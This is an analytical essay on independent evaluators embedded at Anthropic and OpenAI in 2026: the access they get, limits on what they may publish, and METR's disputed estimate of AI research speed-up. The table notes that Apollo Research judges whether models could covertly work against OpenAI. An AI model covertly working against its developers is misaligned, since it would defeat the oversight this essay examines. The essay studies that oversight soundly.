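On 12 September 2026 Amodei pledged to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic with much the same access as an employee. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that evaluators need this access because some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally, long before outsiders usually test it, and others depend on the company's procedures. Apollo's business is evaluating models and it hoped to do this work, so it had an interest in the conclusion. But it fairly points out that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack.

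The companies, worried about trade secrets, first sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic then became more flexible, and on 15 October it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving METR "employee-like access". OpenAI followed on 16 November with a pilot involving four organisations, announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table takes Anthropic's terms from Reuters, and OpenAI's from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and the statements that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

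| Evaluator and company | Task | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Assess risks, incidents and safety practices | Six staff; no veto on findings; Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Review the risk report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons | Narrow scope; needs approval to publish |
| METR at OpenAI | Look for misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within one run and agreed access |
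| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Judge whether models could covertly work against the company | Six staff for four months; two public reports |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Review the company's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Study models' internals during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

Anthropic has largely done what it promised for one evaluator, METR, though METR cannot see customer data or the design of the models. OpenAI's pilot is narrower than Altman's pledge. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, says that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people,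 and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz is pleased with the choice of evaluators but thinks the pilot does not meet the commitment, which seems right as of late November 2026.

One of Apollo's terms shows how much control OpenAI has kept. If an engineer tells Apollo's staff that her team ignored a series of alerts, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip, but it also makes Apollo depend on documents and systems that OpenAI has agreed to show.

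Employees may also hesitate to talk. In October OpenAI fired three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputed this. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Such fear would limit what evaluators learned even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals.

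The companies also choose their evaluators. The first that Anthropic named was Accenture, a consultancy that already ran a joint business group with Anthropic and that Anthropic pays directly for its evaluation work. Tom's Guide reports that a group of evaluators had opposed this kind of commercial tie in an open letter. Lack of time is another constraint. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), whose publisher is suing OpenAI, reports that the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which often missed key details or made mistakes. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, admitted that the field had no good way to understand what large groups of agents were doing, a problem that more access would not have solved.

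### What the advice has changed so far

METR's earlier reviews of Anthropic offer some evidence of what an adviser can achieve. In May 2026 METR (2026) found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion that automated AI research posed little risk. METR criticised the report's use of a staff survey, partly because the sample was small. In October Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review, but Anthropic removed nothing from it.

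The most important disagreement came in November. Anthropic's public report in August had said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express) reports that METR later used benchmark scores to estimate a factor of 1.9, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Because that interval includes values on both sides of 2, the data could not show whether the speedup had reached that level.

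Somebody therefore had to decide what a threshold means when the measurement is this uncertain, which is inference in Abbott's sense. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and thought Anthropic had already crossed a separate threshold in its policy, for "dramatic acceleration". Access also seems to have changed the evaluators' minds, since Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up.

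Outsiders cannot easily check any of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, accepted that this made the report harder to verify, but argued that the details would help other companies go faster and so make the risks worse (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). The argument is reasonable, but it also suits a company preparing to sell shares. McCandlish added that this assessment was separate from the September pledge, so it is not evidence of what METR will publish under the new terms.

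METR has what Abbott calls an advisory role at Anthropic. It can interpret the company's figures in public and say where it disagrees, but Anthropic decides whether it has crossed a threshold and how to respond. McCandlish promised a report on where the company stood against its own policy, along with new safety measures. If Anthropic slowed a training run as a result, that would be much better evidence of authority than the access itself. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the arrangement may achieve little if the findings have little influence on companies' decisions. The terms reported so far do not let an evaluator stop anything.
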